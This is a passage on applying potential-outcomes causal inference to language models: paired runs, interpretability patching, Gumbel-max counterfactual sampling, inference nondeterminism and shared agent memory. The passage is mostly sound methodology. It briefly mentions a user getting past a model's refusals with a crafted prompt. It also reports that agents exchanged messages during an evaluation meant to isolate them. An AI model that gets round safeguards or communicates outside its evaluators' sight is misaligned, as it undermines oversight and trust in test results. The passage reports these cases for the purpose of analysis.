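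The column means are the same as for the patients, but the pattern is different. The drug cured one patient and harmed nobody, whereas the sentence corrected two answers and spoiled one. A randomised trial that recorded only recoveries could not distinguish these patterns, however large it was, because it would yield only the two means. The researcher can see the difference in her table. She can also settle, for the prompts she ran, the question Fisher and Neyman disagreed about. Fisher's hypothesis that the treatment has no effect on any unit is false, because the answer to prompt 1 changed.

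### Solved or absent

The model still processed the question with and without the added sentence one after the other, so her experiment is an instance of Holland's scientific solution. That solution assumes temporal stability, which follows from the frozen weights and deterministic computation, and causal transience, which follows from the absence of carried-over state. Running two copies simultaneously on two machines would also require an assumption, unit homogeneity, because there would then be two units.

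Her evidence for the assumptions is better than that of a laboratory scientist, who has to infer stability from the equipment's past behavior. She can compare two copies of the weights byte by byte, read the program that runs them, and clear the context before each run. She can also run $c$, then $t$, then $c$ again, and check that the two control answers match. The assumptions are still, strictly speaking, what Holland calls untestable, because no check can show what the computer would have produced without the sentence at the moment it was processing the sentence. But the remaining doubts, such as whether a memory fault affected only one run, apply to any calculator too.

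Holland also discusses John Stuart Mill's *method of difference* (1843), which compares two instances with "every circumstance in common save one". Holland considers it almost an exact statement of a causal effect, and represents the shared circumstances by using the same unit in both instances. Few experiments come as close to Mill's requirement as two runs of a frozen network.

Whether the fundamental problem is solved or absent here depends on how we define the unit. If the unit is an abstract computation, such as these weights applied to this prompt, the two potential outcomes are two values of one function. The problem is then absent, because neither value depends on when it is computed and computing one does not prevent computing the other, just as working out $7 \times 8$ does not prevent working out $7 \times 9$. If the unit is a particular run on a particular machine at a particular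 time, each unit receives only one condition, so the problem is present but solved. Imbens and Rubin's rule that the same object at a different time is a different unit leads to the second view.

For a researcher with the weights on her own computer, both views give the same number. They differ when the question is about a particular past event. Suppose a company's model gave a user dangerous instructions last week, and an investigator asks whether it would have refused if the user had left out one sentence. He can run the transcript again without the sentence, but this shows what the model does now. To draw a conclusion about last week's conversation, he has to establish that the company has not since changed the weights, the hidden instructions that precede the user's text, or the sampling settings. Someone who believes that both outcomes can be observed on a fixed model may not think to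 check this.

### Treatment effects "without" potential outcomes

Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, hold that both outcomes can be observed. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo answer the Bank of England's inflation survey in the role of real respondents, each described by age, income, housing and similar characteristics. The treatment was a few lines of price news in the prompt. In the February 2023 version, food prices had risen by 17% and energy prices by about 88%. The model's training data ended in September 2021, before the surge in UK inflation, so it did not include this news.

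Anesti and colleagues write that their analysis of treatment effects "does not need to rely on the potential outcomes framework", because they can always observe the same simulated subject under any treatment. They then define the effect on subject $i$, with characteristics $x_i$, as

$$\tau_i = g(t=1;\, x_i) - g(t=0;\, x_i),$$

where $g$ is the model's answer converted to a number. This is Holland's unit-level effect in different notation, with $g(t=1; x_i)$ for $Y_t(u)$ and $g(t=0; x_i)$ for $Y_c(u)$. Their average effect is likewise the mean of these differences. They have kept the potential outcomes and dropped only the claim that nobody can observe both. At a temperature of zero, the price news raised the average answer about current inflation from 3.2% to 10.8%, an effect of 7.6 percentage points.

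Their study also shows how much the comparison depends on its premises. When they gave the survey to successive OpenAI models without any price news, the average answer rose by about 3 percentage points per year of release date, even among models with the same stated training cutoff. They suspect that later fine-tuning on users' preferences leaked information about the surge. A researcher who took control answers from one version and treated answers from a version released a year later could therefore mistake 3 points of drift for an effect. They also shuffled the answer options, because models are sensitive to their order. The order must be the same in both of a subject's runs, or $\tau_i$ will mix the effect of the news with the effect of the shuffle. A temperature of 1.5 best reproduced the overall distribution of human answers, but at that temperature each answer is one random draw from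 many possible answers. They used a temperature of zero for most of their analysis, partly to avoid this uncertainty.

Being able to observe every potential outcome doesn't settle which comparison to make. Anesti and colleagues group the news into food and restaurants, energy, and everything else. Each group can take its surge value or its historical average, so each simulated subject has eight potential outcomes, all of them observable. "The effect of the energy news" could be the change it makes when the other two groups are at their averages, or the change when both are surging. Anesti and colleagues use the *Shapley value*, a weighted average that originated in game theory as a way to divide a payoff among players. Writing $g(a, e, b)$ for the answer, with 1 for a surge value and 0 for an average, and with energy in the middle position, the Shapley value for energy is

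$$\begin{aligned}
&\tfrac{1}{3}\big[g(0,1,0)-g(0,0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{6}\big[g(1,1,0)-g(1,0,0)\big] \\
&+ \tfrac{1}{6}\big[g(0,1,1)-g(0,0,1)\big] + \tfrac{1}{3}\big[g(1,1,1)-g(1,0,1)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the energy news raises one subject's answer by 6 points when the other two news groups are normal, by 3 when only one of them is surging, and by 2 when both are. The Shapley value is then about 3.7 points. All four numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. Holland's rule that an effect is always relative to a stated alternative still applies when no data are missing.

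Other researchers use the complete table to test statistical methods. In *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), a user draws a graph of which variables affect which, and a language model supplies the probabilities that link them. The resulting simulation produces both potential outcomes for every unit. Researchers can then hide one outcome per unit, as in real data, and check whether a method for estimating individual effects recovers it.

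### Pearl's three rungs and the claim that counterfactuals are unverifiable

The argument that a model can be run twice implies that it is easy to verify claims about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) appear to hold the opposite view in *Position*, a paper on interpretability, the study of how a network's internal activations produce its behaviour. They describe such claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision".

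Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's classification, which sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. They illustrate it with refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

- Association, the lowest rung, concerns what goes together. Do certain activations predict whether the model will refuse? If they do, an outside observer can read off the coming refusal, but the model itself may not use those activations to produce it.
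- Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes something. If a researcher overwrites the activations $h$ with chosen values $\tilde{h}$, does the model refuse more often? A yes shows that this edit changes refusal on the prompts tested.
- Counterfactuals concern one particular case. A user got past the model's refusals with a cleverly worded prompt $x_0$, and the model complied. Which change to $h$ would have made it refuse on that occasion?

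Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not by itself support claims on the next. With patients, an intervention can show the average effect of a treatment without showing what would have happened to each individual under the alternative. Likewise, a model's refusal rate could stay at 50% after an edit even if the edit reversed whether the model refuses each prompt. But a researcher who recorded a frozen model's response to each prompt with and without each edit already has the counterfactual answers for the prompts and edits she tried.

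Joshi and colleagues use another example to explain why they expect more difficulty. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have output if the activations in its fifth layer had taken the values they take for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure answers such questions in three steps. *Abduction* uses what happened to infer the background factors behind this run. *Action* replaces the activations. *Prediction* runs the model forward with those background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run into another, performs only the action because it lacks a structural model for the other two steps.

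For a frozen, deterministic network, this seems too pessimistic. The only background factor that varies between runs is the prompt, which the researcher already knows, so abduction is trivial. The remaining layers are the structural model, and running them is the prediction. Patching then performs all three steps. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open when patching coincides with a counterfactual, and under the three premises it does so for any edit that someone has specified as exact values for exact activations. If they predict "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower prompt, one forward pass will show whether they are right. (If the software samples its answers, even the meaning of the question becomes disputed, as Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows.)

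Their claim is much stronger when the intervention is on a concept. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" does not specify which activations to change. To answer it, a researcher must first know which activations carry the recognition of harm and nothing else. "Controlled supervision" most plausibly refers to evidence that could establish this, such as pairs of texts that differ only in one known concept. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. No analysis of those data can separate the two, so nobody could say what an edit to "sentiment" alone would have done. The researcher can observe the outcome of any edit she can specify, but here she has no definition of the treatment.

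In a pilot study, they used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The researchers checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them. The third, counterfactual rung of their scheme also includes claims that use words such as "encodes" or phrases such as "the circuit". But calling a set of components "the circuit" implies that no other set would do, which is a claim about much more than a single prompt. So the claims they regard as unverifiable are mostly about which concept an activation represents and which mechanism is the only one. It is usually easy to find out whether a particular prompt would have produced a different output under a particular edit.

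### Dawid's objection to unobservable pairs

The statistician Philip Dawid criticized potential outcomes long before anyone applied them to language models. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he objects that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test an assumption about one, although a study's conclusions may depend on such assumptions. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for inferring the likely effects of applying a treatment.

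The tables of patients and prompts show what is at stake. How much the effect varies between units depends on how the two potential outcomes go together:

$$\text{Var}(Y_t - Y_c) = \text{Var}(Y_t) + \text{Var}(Y_c) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_t, Y_c).$$

The first two terms are 0.1875 and 0.25 in both tables. The covariance is 0.125 for the patients and −0.125 for the prompts, so the variance of the effect is 0.19 for the patients and 0.69 for the prompts. A trial can estimate the first two terms but not the covariance, because we never observe both outcomes for the same patient. A statistician who says that the drug harms nobody is therefore making an assumption that the trial cannot test. On a frozen model, we can observe both outcomes for each prompt and calculate the covariance, so this part of Dawid's objection does not apply.

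He also has a more philosophical objection. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that potential outcomes make sense only in a universe whose present state and physical laws completely determine its future, and that even there we would lack the information to use them. A frozen network at a temperature of zero is close to a small universe of this kind, and the researcher has all the information. The paper adds that events after the treatment are a problem even under determinism. No outside event intervenes between an edit and the end of a forward pass. But if the model is an agent that searches the web, freezing the model doesn't freeze the search results, which may change between its first run and its second.

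Dawid's alternative, which he develops in full in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021), treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. That person must choose between $t$ and $c$ for the next case and wants to predict the outcome of each choice. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls this "hypothetical forecasting" and separates it from reasoning about counterfactuals. On this view, comparing two runs of a model requires no counterfactual, because the researcher made both choices and saw both results. A developer deciding whether to add "Check your work" to every future prompt doesn't need the paired outcomes. The developer only needs to know that accuracy was 50% without the sentence and 75% with it. The investigator of last week's dangerous answer does need a counterfactual, because he is asking about one case whose outcome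 he already knows. Dawid admits in the same interview that, to his annoyance, he has not managed to escape counterfactuals.

Other statisticians and computer scientists rejected the objection in its original setting. Pearl (2000), replying in the same journal issue, called "counterfactual" a misnomer and argued that counterfactual statements have as clear an empirical message as any scientific law. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, later showed that an essentially equivalent version of Dawid's own theory has the same structure as one form of the potential-outcomes approach. Pearl's reply applies well to neural networks, because anyone with the weights can run them under conditions that have not yet occurred.

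### From tested cases to a distribution

The average effect of 0.25 is exact only for the four prompts. A claim about exam questions in general is still an inference from a sample, as it was when the researcher had 50 questions. Claims about a network's internals usually also rely on a sample of edits, because the researcher cannot try them all. For example, GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers often study, has 144 *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in the text. Editing each head separately takes 144 runs per prompt. Editing every possible combination of heads would take $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, runs per prompt, so researchers can observe any one of these outcomes but only a tiny fraction of them all.

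Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this as an ordinary problem of estimation. Asiaee's causal model of a network contains no randomness. Once the input $x$ and the intervention $i$ are fixed, so are all the activations and the output. Chance enters only because the evaluator draws inputs from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and interventions from a distribution $\Pi$, both of which she must declare. Each run gets a score $s(x, i)$ between 0 and 1, and the estimand is the average score over everything she might have drawn:

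$$\theta = E\big[s(X, I)\big], \qquad X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi.$$

One of Asiaee's tests uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". The evaluator also prepares a corrupted version of the prompt, and she measures behaviour by $g$, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". She then runs the corrupted prompt but copies the activations of a few chosen heads from the clean run. The *recovery* is

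$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If $g$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, patching those heads recovers 75% of the behaviour. Asiaee clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, because the guarantees require bounded scores. Clipping changes the estimand. For example, two prompts with recoveries of 1.6 and 0.4 average 1.0 before clipping and 0.7 after.

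If the evaluator fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality bounds her error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, her estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.0 percentage points. In practice, evaluators watch the results come in and stop when the results look good. The formula does not allow for this, and each look is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore divides the 5% risk among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$, and using $\delta_n$ in place of $\delta$ gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain $\theta$ at once with probability at least 95%. The evaluator can then stop at any time, but the margin at 2,000 runs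 widens to 7.0 points.

A second construction recovers most of the lost precision. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, imagine a gambler who starts with \$1 and bets before every run on whether the score will fall above or below $m$. After $n$ runs he has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_j (s_j - m)\big),$$

where $s_j$ is the score on run $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is his bet, which he may base only on earlier runs. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that he ever reaches \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The method discards every $m$ whose gambler has reached \$20. When the scores vary little, gamblers who bet against wrong values get rich quickly and the interval shrinks fast. In the GPT-2 test, the margin after 2,000 runs was about 0.5 points. Asiaee also checked the intervals in 500 repetitions of each of several set-ups, including one with constant peeking.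 The betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of repetitions. Asiaee describes this as always reaching the intended level, although 93% would be slightly short of the 95% that the main experiments use.

The evaluator may also want to look for failures by oversampling edits likely to cause them, which would normally bias the average. Suppose 10% of the edits in $\Pi$ affect a suspicious layer, and a simplified model disagrees with the original after 80% of those edits and 5% of the others. The true disagreement rate is 12.5%. If she draws 70% of her edits from $\Pi$ and aims the other 30% at the suspicious layer, that layer receives 37% of the edits, and the raw disagreement rate rises to about 33%. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by the edit's probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the sampling scheme she used. With weights of 0.27 for the suspicious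 layer and 1.43 for the rest, the weighted average is again 12.5% in expectation. In Asiaee's experiments, this kind of sampling was better at finding failures than at confirming high scores, which in one case took roughly twice as many runs.

The result can depend on the distribution of edits the evaluator declares. Asiaee trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and built a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. On each trial, the evaluator replaced some of those units' values with their values for a different image, in both versions, and checked whether the two still predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10% chance of replacement, the predictions agreed on 99.0% of trials, and 64 runs were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. At a 50% chance, they agreed on only 68.9%. The evaluator saw both predictions on every trial, so the gap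 comes from the higher replacement rate and not from missing outcomes.

Asiaee states that the method estimates a quantity and does not identify a mechanism. In GPT-2 Small, copying a set of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour on average, and copying a set of 13 recovered 97.2%. Both sets were certified as recovering at least 95%, the smaller after 840 runs and the larger after 357. Neither certificate shows which set of heads the model relies on.

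## Random outputs and runs that affect one another

The argument that a researcher can see both outcomes on a fixed model assumed that the same request always gets the same answer. In ordinary use, it often doesn't. The software samples each answer at random, so it is unclear what one particular run would have produced under the other condition. There can also be interference between runs, because the model runs on a server that handles many people's requests at once and some systems keep notes from earlier sessions.

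### How many answers would flip

Suppose a model says yes to a question with probability 0.6 under control and 0.7 under treatment. If the unit is the prompt and its potential outcomes are random, as Imbens and Rubin allow, the effect is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.1. For a one-word answer, the researcher can compute both probabilities from the network's scores without sampling, so no outcome is missing.

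If the unit is a single sampled response, she may want to know whether this particular answer would have been different under the other condition. The two probabilities don't settle that. Let $q$ be the share of runs that would give yes under both conditions. Then $0.6 - q$ of the runs would change from yes to no under treatment, $0.7 - q$ would change from no to yes, and the remaining $q - 0.3$ would give no either way. None of these shares can be negative, so $q$ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The share of runs that flip is

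$$(0.6 - q) + (0.7 - q) = 1.3 - 2q,$$

which is 0.1 when $q = 0.6$ and 0.7 when $q = 0.3$. If the two draws are independent, $q = 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and the share is 0.46.

| How the draws go together | Yes under both | Yes to no | No to yes | No under both | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As similar as possible | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
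| As different as possible | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.70 |

For any two probabilities $p_c$ and $p_t$, the same reasoning gives

$$|p_t - p_c| \;\le\; \text{share of flips} \;\le\; \min(p_c + p_t,\; 2 - p_c - p_t).$$

The average effect is 0.1 in every row because it is the share of outputs that change to yes minus the share that change to no. It therefore doesn't determine how many outputs change, which is the gap Dawid complained about. Sampling reintroduces that gap even when the model's weights are completely known.

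Running the model once under each condition and counting how often the answers differ doesn't show how often the treatment changes the answer. Two independent runs under control differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), which is more than the 46% for one control run and one treatment run, so the count almost entirely reflects random sampling.

The difference of 0.1 is enough for a developer choosing a prompt for future users, but not for someone investigating a dangerous answer the model gave last week. Suppose that yes means the model gave the dangerous instructions, and that the treatment is a sentence in the prompt that the investigator suspects. He knows that the sentence was there and that the model complied. The chance that the model would have refused without the sentence is $(0.7 - q)/0.7$, which could be anything from 14% to 57%. Even a million runs under each condition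 would not narrow this range.

### Fixing the random numbers

A computer's random numbers usually come from a program, so a researcher can record and reuse them. The unit is then a prompt plus a list of random numbers, and it has exactly one answer under each condition. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a way to do this for choices among any number of options. Oberst and Sontag wanted to examine treatment policies learned from hospital data by asking which patients who died would have lived under the new policy, though their own test used simulated patients with sepsis. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail.

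1. For each option $i$, draw a number $u_i$ evenly between 0 and 1, and turn it into Gumbel noise, $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
2. Add the noise to the logarithm of the option's probability, giving $\ln p_i + g_i$.
3. Choose the option with the largest total. Over many draws, each option wins with probability exactly $p_i$.
4. For the counterfactual, keep every $g_i$, put in the probabilities from the other condition, and choose again.

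Suppose the draws are 0.44 for yes and 0.61 for no, which give noise of 0.20 and 0.70. Under control the totals are $-0.51 + 0.20 = -0.31$ for yes and $-0.92 + 0.70 = -0.22$ for no, so the model outputs no. Under treatment the totals are $-0.16$ for yes and $-0.50$ for no, so the output flips to yes.

The model outputs yes whenever $g_{\text{no}} - g_{\text{yes}}$ is below $\ln(p_{\text{yes}}/p_{\text{no}})$. This threshold is 0.41 under control and 0.85 under treatment. The difference in noise falls below 0.41 in 60% of draws and below 0.85 in 70%, so 10% of runs flip, all from no to yes. With two options, then, the Gumbel-max method always gives the smallest possible number of flips.

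It does so because it has what Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. A run can switch from its original option to another only if the other option's probability rose by a larger factor than the original option's did. With two options this implies *monotonicity*, meaning that no individual run moves against the average effect. Epidemiologists sometimes assume monotonicity about patients, for instance that a drug that helps on average harms nobody. Oberst and Sontag describe this assumption as plausible but untestable.

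Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues applied the method to whole texts in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model samples each token using new random noise, so they store the state of the random-number generator at each position. To find out how an answer would have continued if one word had been different, they change the word, keep everything before it, and replay the same noise from there on. Reusing the original seed would not work, because the generator would restart its sequence in the middle of the text and match the noise to the wrong positions.

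In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure and loses everything she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the rest. With fresh noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed identical until partway through the third sentence, then diverged to a happy ending in which her lost love returns. Because the noise was the same, the changed name accounts for that difference. Across 4,000 altered answers to questions from real users, reusing the noise also kept the text closer to the original than sampling afresh did. However, the noise is tied to positions in the text, so once the new version is a word longer than the original, each later word gets noise that was first used at a different place in the sentence.

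They used the same technique on fictional census records, asking what income the model would have given each person if their sex had been different. Men and women had exactly the same median income in Llama 3 8B's records, but the replayed records still showed an effect. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. How the sampler works affects the number of people whose income stays the same in such an experiment, but not the average change.

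When only the text was recorded, and not the noise, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, reconstruct noise that could have produced it. At each position they draw the winning total first, then draw every other token's total on condition that it is smaller, and subtract the scores to get the noise. This is Pearl's abduction step, which is no longer trivial because many sets of noise fit the same text. The result is therefore a range of possible counterfactuals. In the yes-or-no example, an investigator with the recorded noise could tell whether the model would have refused. An investigator who knew only that the model complied could tell only that the chance of a refusal was 1 in 7, the lowest value that the bounds allow.

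Ravfogel and colleagues used their reconstruction to look for side effects of editing a model. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome. They took 75 sentences in which the unedited model had put the museum in Paris and replayed each through the edited model, which named Rome in 54.6% of cases and still named Paris in the rest. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from a Bernard le Gendre to a Pope Hadrian. Continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences also changed, by a typical edit distance of 10% to 15%. Some of these changes accumulate because one different token alters the context for all the tokens after it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recorded noise to produce alternative versions of a student's writing that keep the random part of the original.

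### Different samplers, different counterfactuals

Cases with three or more options show how much the Gumbel-max method's answer about what would have happened depends on the choice of method.

Oberst and Sontag give an example with four options, whose probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 under one condition and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 under the other. An older way to sample is to lay the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draw one number, and pick the option whose interval contains it. If the options are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and the run chose option 2, the number drawn was between 0.25 and 0.50. Under the new probabilities, that interval belongs to option 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same interval belongs to option 4. Both orders give every option the correct probability under both conditions, so no amount of output data could show which order was used, even though the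 order determines what this run would have chosen under the new probabilities.

We can also work out what the Gumbel-max method gives. Writing $p_j$ and $p'_j$ for the probabilities under the two conditions, the chance that option $i$ wins both times is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j \max\!\left(\dfrac{p_j}{p_i},\, \dfrac{p'_j}{p'_i}\right)}.$$

For option 2 this is $1/(1 + 1 + 1.2 + 2)$, or 0.19. Option 2 initially wins 25% of the time, so about 77% of those runs would choose it again, and the other 23% would switch to option 4.

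| Sampling method | A run that chose option 2 would have chosen |
|---|---|
| End to end, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Option 3, always |
| End to end, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | Option 4, always |
| Gumbel-max | Option 2 (77%) or option 4 (23%) |
| Fewest possible changes | Option 2, always |

The method in the last row moves a run only when its option has lost probability, and only to an option that has gained some. Option 2 has the same probability under both conditions, so none of its runs move. For this pair of conditions, the method satisfies counterfactual stability, as Gumbel-max does. Stability therefore rules out the switch to option 3, whose probability fell, but it doesn't determine a single answer. The problem is milder with only two options, because laying them end to end in either order gives the same 10% of flips.

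For the patients with sepsis, we can't tell whether any of these counterfactuals is true, because nobody knows the mechanism that turns a probability of death into a death. Oberst and Sontag say that assumptions about this mechanism "cannot be tested by data". Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel noise by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long used similar models of how people choose. Chatzi and colleagues report an objection from Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it sometimes allows counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

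A language model's sampler is a program that somebody wrote, unlike a patient's body. If the server used the Gumbel-max method and kept its random numbers, the question of what it would have produced from those numbers under the other condition has a correct answer. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses this method. The answer depends on both the weights and the sampler. The weights alone determine only the probabilities, so the same weights with another sampler would have a different counterfactual.

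Whether the random numbers should stay the same is also debatable. If the user had left out a sentence, the request might have reached the server just ahead of somebody else's and drawn different numbers. The literal answer to "what would have happened?" might then be closer to an independent draw. Holding the noise fixed is a sensible way to remove luck from the comparison, but it is a choice of which comparison to make. An investigator who reports that the model "would have refused" should say which sampler they assumed and whether they held its noise fixed.

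### Comparing models with shared noise

None of this matters for average effects, where shared noise is useful. Corvelo Benz and colleagues have several models answer the same questions with the same random numbers, so that no model is luckier than another. As with pairing by question, the variance of the difference between two models' scores falls by twice their covariance, so the comparison becomes more precise if shared noise tends to make the models right or wrong together. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the variance falls from 0.45 to 0.09, so only a fifth as many samples are needed. The same calculation applies to one model with and without an added sentence in the prompt. In their tests, two small Llama models needed 40% fewer samples on computer science questions to reach a given accuracy, and very similar models needed up to 75% fewer. Very different models need almost as many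 samples as before, because their scores under shared noise are hardly correlated.

Many leaderboards instead rank models by *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer. With win rates, shared noise can change the result itself. Corvelo Benz and colleagues imagine three models answering two questions, each of which has one good answer and one bad one.

| Model | Chance of good answer, question 1 | Chance of good answer, question 2 | Win rate, independent noise | Win rate, shared noise |
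|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.155 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.023 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.162 | 0.030 |

C ranks first and A last under independent noise, but A ranks first under shared noise. More data would not reconcile the rankings, because each win comes from comparing two answers, so the share of wins depends on how their random draws are related. A milder difference appeared in a test on 500 questions from a public chatbot site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama 8B and a compressed copy of it tied for first under independent noise, but the original alone came first under shared noise.

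They suggest that a model's apparent advantage under independent sampling may not be genuine. A simpler conclusion is that the win rate is a poor estimand. The difference between a model's wins and losses depends only on the average scores, so it is the same under either kind of noise. In the example, A has the largest difference, followed by C and then B, the same order as their average chances of a good answer.

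### Other people's requests

Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling and should give identical answers to identical requests. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). They asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was given as Queens, New York, in 992 answers and New York City in the other eight.

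The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. A server processes requests in batches to save time, and the fastest order in which to add numbers depends on the size of the batch. The token scores for one user's prompt can therefore shift very slightly with the number of other requests waiting. At a temperature of zero, this changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, but a long answer has many places where that can happen, and the texts diverge after the first different token.

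He and colleagues rewrote the main operations so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, although the model ran more slowly. Their diagnosis also helps in deciding what the unit is. The server as a whole was already close to deterministic, since the same batch would give the same answers, and it looked random only to a user who could not see the rest of the batch.

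This dependence is not always interference in the framework's sense, because strangers' requests are not units in the study. If they arrive independently of the treatment, they add a little noise without changing the average effect. Problems arise when the batches differ between conditions. A researcher might run all her control prompts at night, when the server is quiet, and her treated prompts at midday. She might also send the whole experiment at once, so that her prompts share batches and the longer treated prompts change how the server groups them. She can prevent the first problem by mixing the two conditions in random order. For the second, she needs either software whose results do not depend on the batch or batches that she assigns as a whole to one condition.

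### Memory shared between runs

Rounding errors are tiny, but a shared memory can carry a complete solution from one run to another. Some assistants store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. A coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, may leave a note in a folder that the next agent reads. In both cases, the first run changes the second run's starting conditions, even if the weights are frozen and the conversation starts empty.

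Suppose agents run in isolation solve a task 60% of the time without a certain hint and 70% of the time with it. A researcher then runs them all in one folder, where half of the agents without the hint find notes from an agent that had it. If the notes help as much as the hint would, the success rate for agents without the hint rises to 65%, and the researcher measures an effect of 5 points instead of 10. The researcher can't detect the problem from the two success rates alone. Giving every run a fresh copy of the environment prevents it, provided the copies are really separate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

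When agents are meant to work together, isolating them would change the thing under study. The researcher can instead treat each group of agents as one unit and assign whole groups to one condition or the other, as school researchers do when pupils affect one another. This reduces the sample size, since ten groups of 100 agents count as ten units.

### Decision makers who remember earlier cases

People also carry memories from case to case, which complicates experiments on whether an algorithm improves their decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to detain defendants before trial saw a computer's risk score only in even-numbered cases. The experiment's design treats each case as a separate unit, but a judge who sees the score in half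 of her cases may get into the habit of ignoring it to treat all defendants alike.

In one of Raji and Liu's models, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she would otherwise have rejected is $b + a \times$ (the share of her earlier cases that came with a score). They prove that SUTVA fails if this chance depends on earlier assignments and the algorithm sometimes disagrees with the judge. A decision about one defendant then depends on whether the judge saw scores for previous defendants.

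In this model, the failure makes the trial underestimate the effect of introducing the score everywhere. Let $b = 0.3$ and $a = 0.4$, and suppose that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 50 points. A judge who always sees the score follows it in 70% of the cases where it would change her decision, so introducing it everywhere would raise detentions by 35 points. A judge who sees it in half of her cases follows it only 50% of the time, so the trial's estimate is 25 points. In another of the paper's models, judges tire of high-risk warnings, and the same trial overestimates the effect.

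Raji and Liu prove what follows if judges behave in these ways, but they do not show that judges do. They cite psychological research that makes such habits plausible, but their own test uses the Wisconsin data to simulate new decisions from the models, so it can show only how large the bias would be if judges had them. An earlier test by the team that ran the original trial found no significant carry-over between cases. Raji and Liu respond that this test reshuffled the order of the cases while keeping the overall share of cases with scores, so it could not detect a habit that depends on that share.

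They propose randomising judges, so that some see the score in every case and others in none. This measures the effect of a consistent policy, but the unit becomes the judge, and because judges differ, a real trial would need many of them. Their example has two judges, and the calculation works because they assume that the judges are identical. A language model that reads each case in a separate session avoids the problem of one case influencing another, though one that reads all the cases in a single conversation could behave much like a judge.

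### A design that states its assumptions

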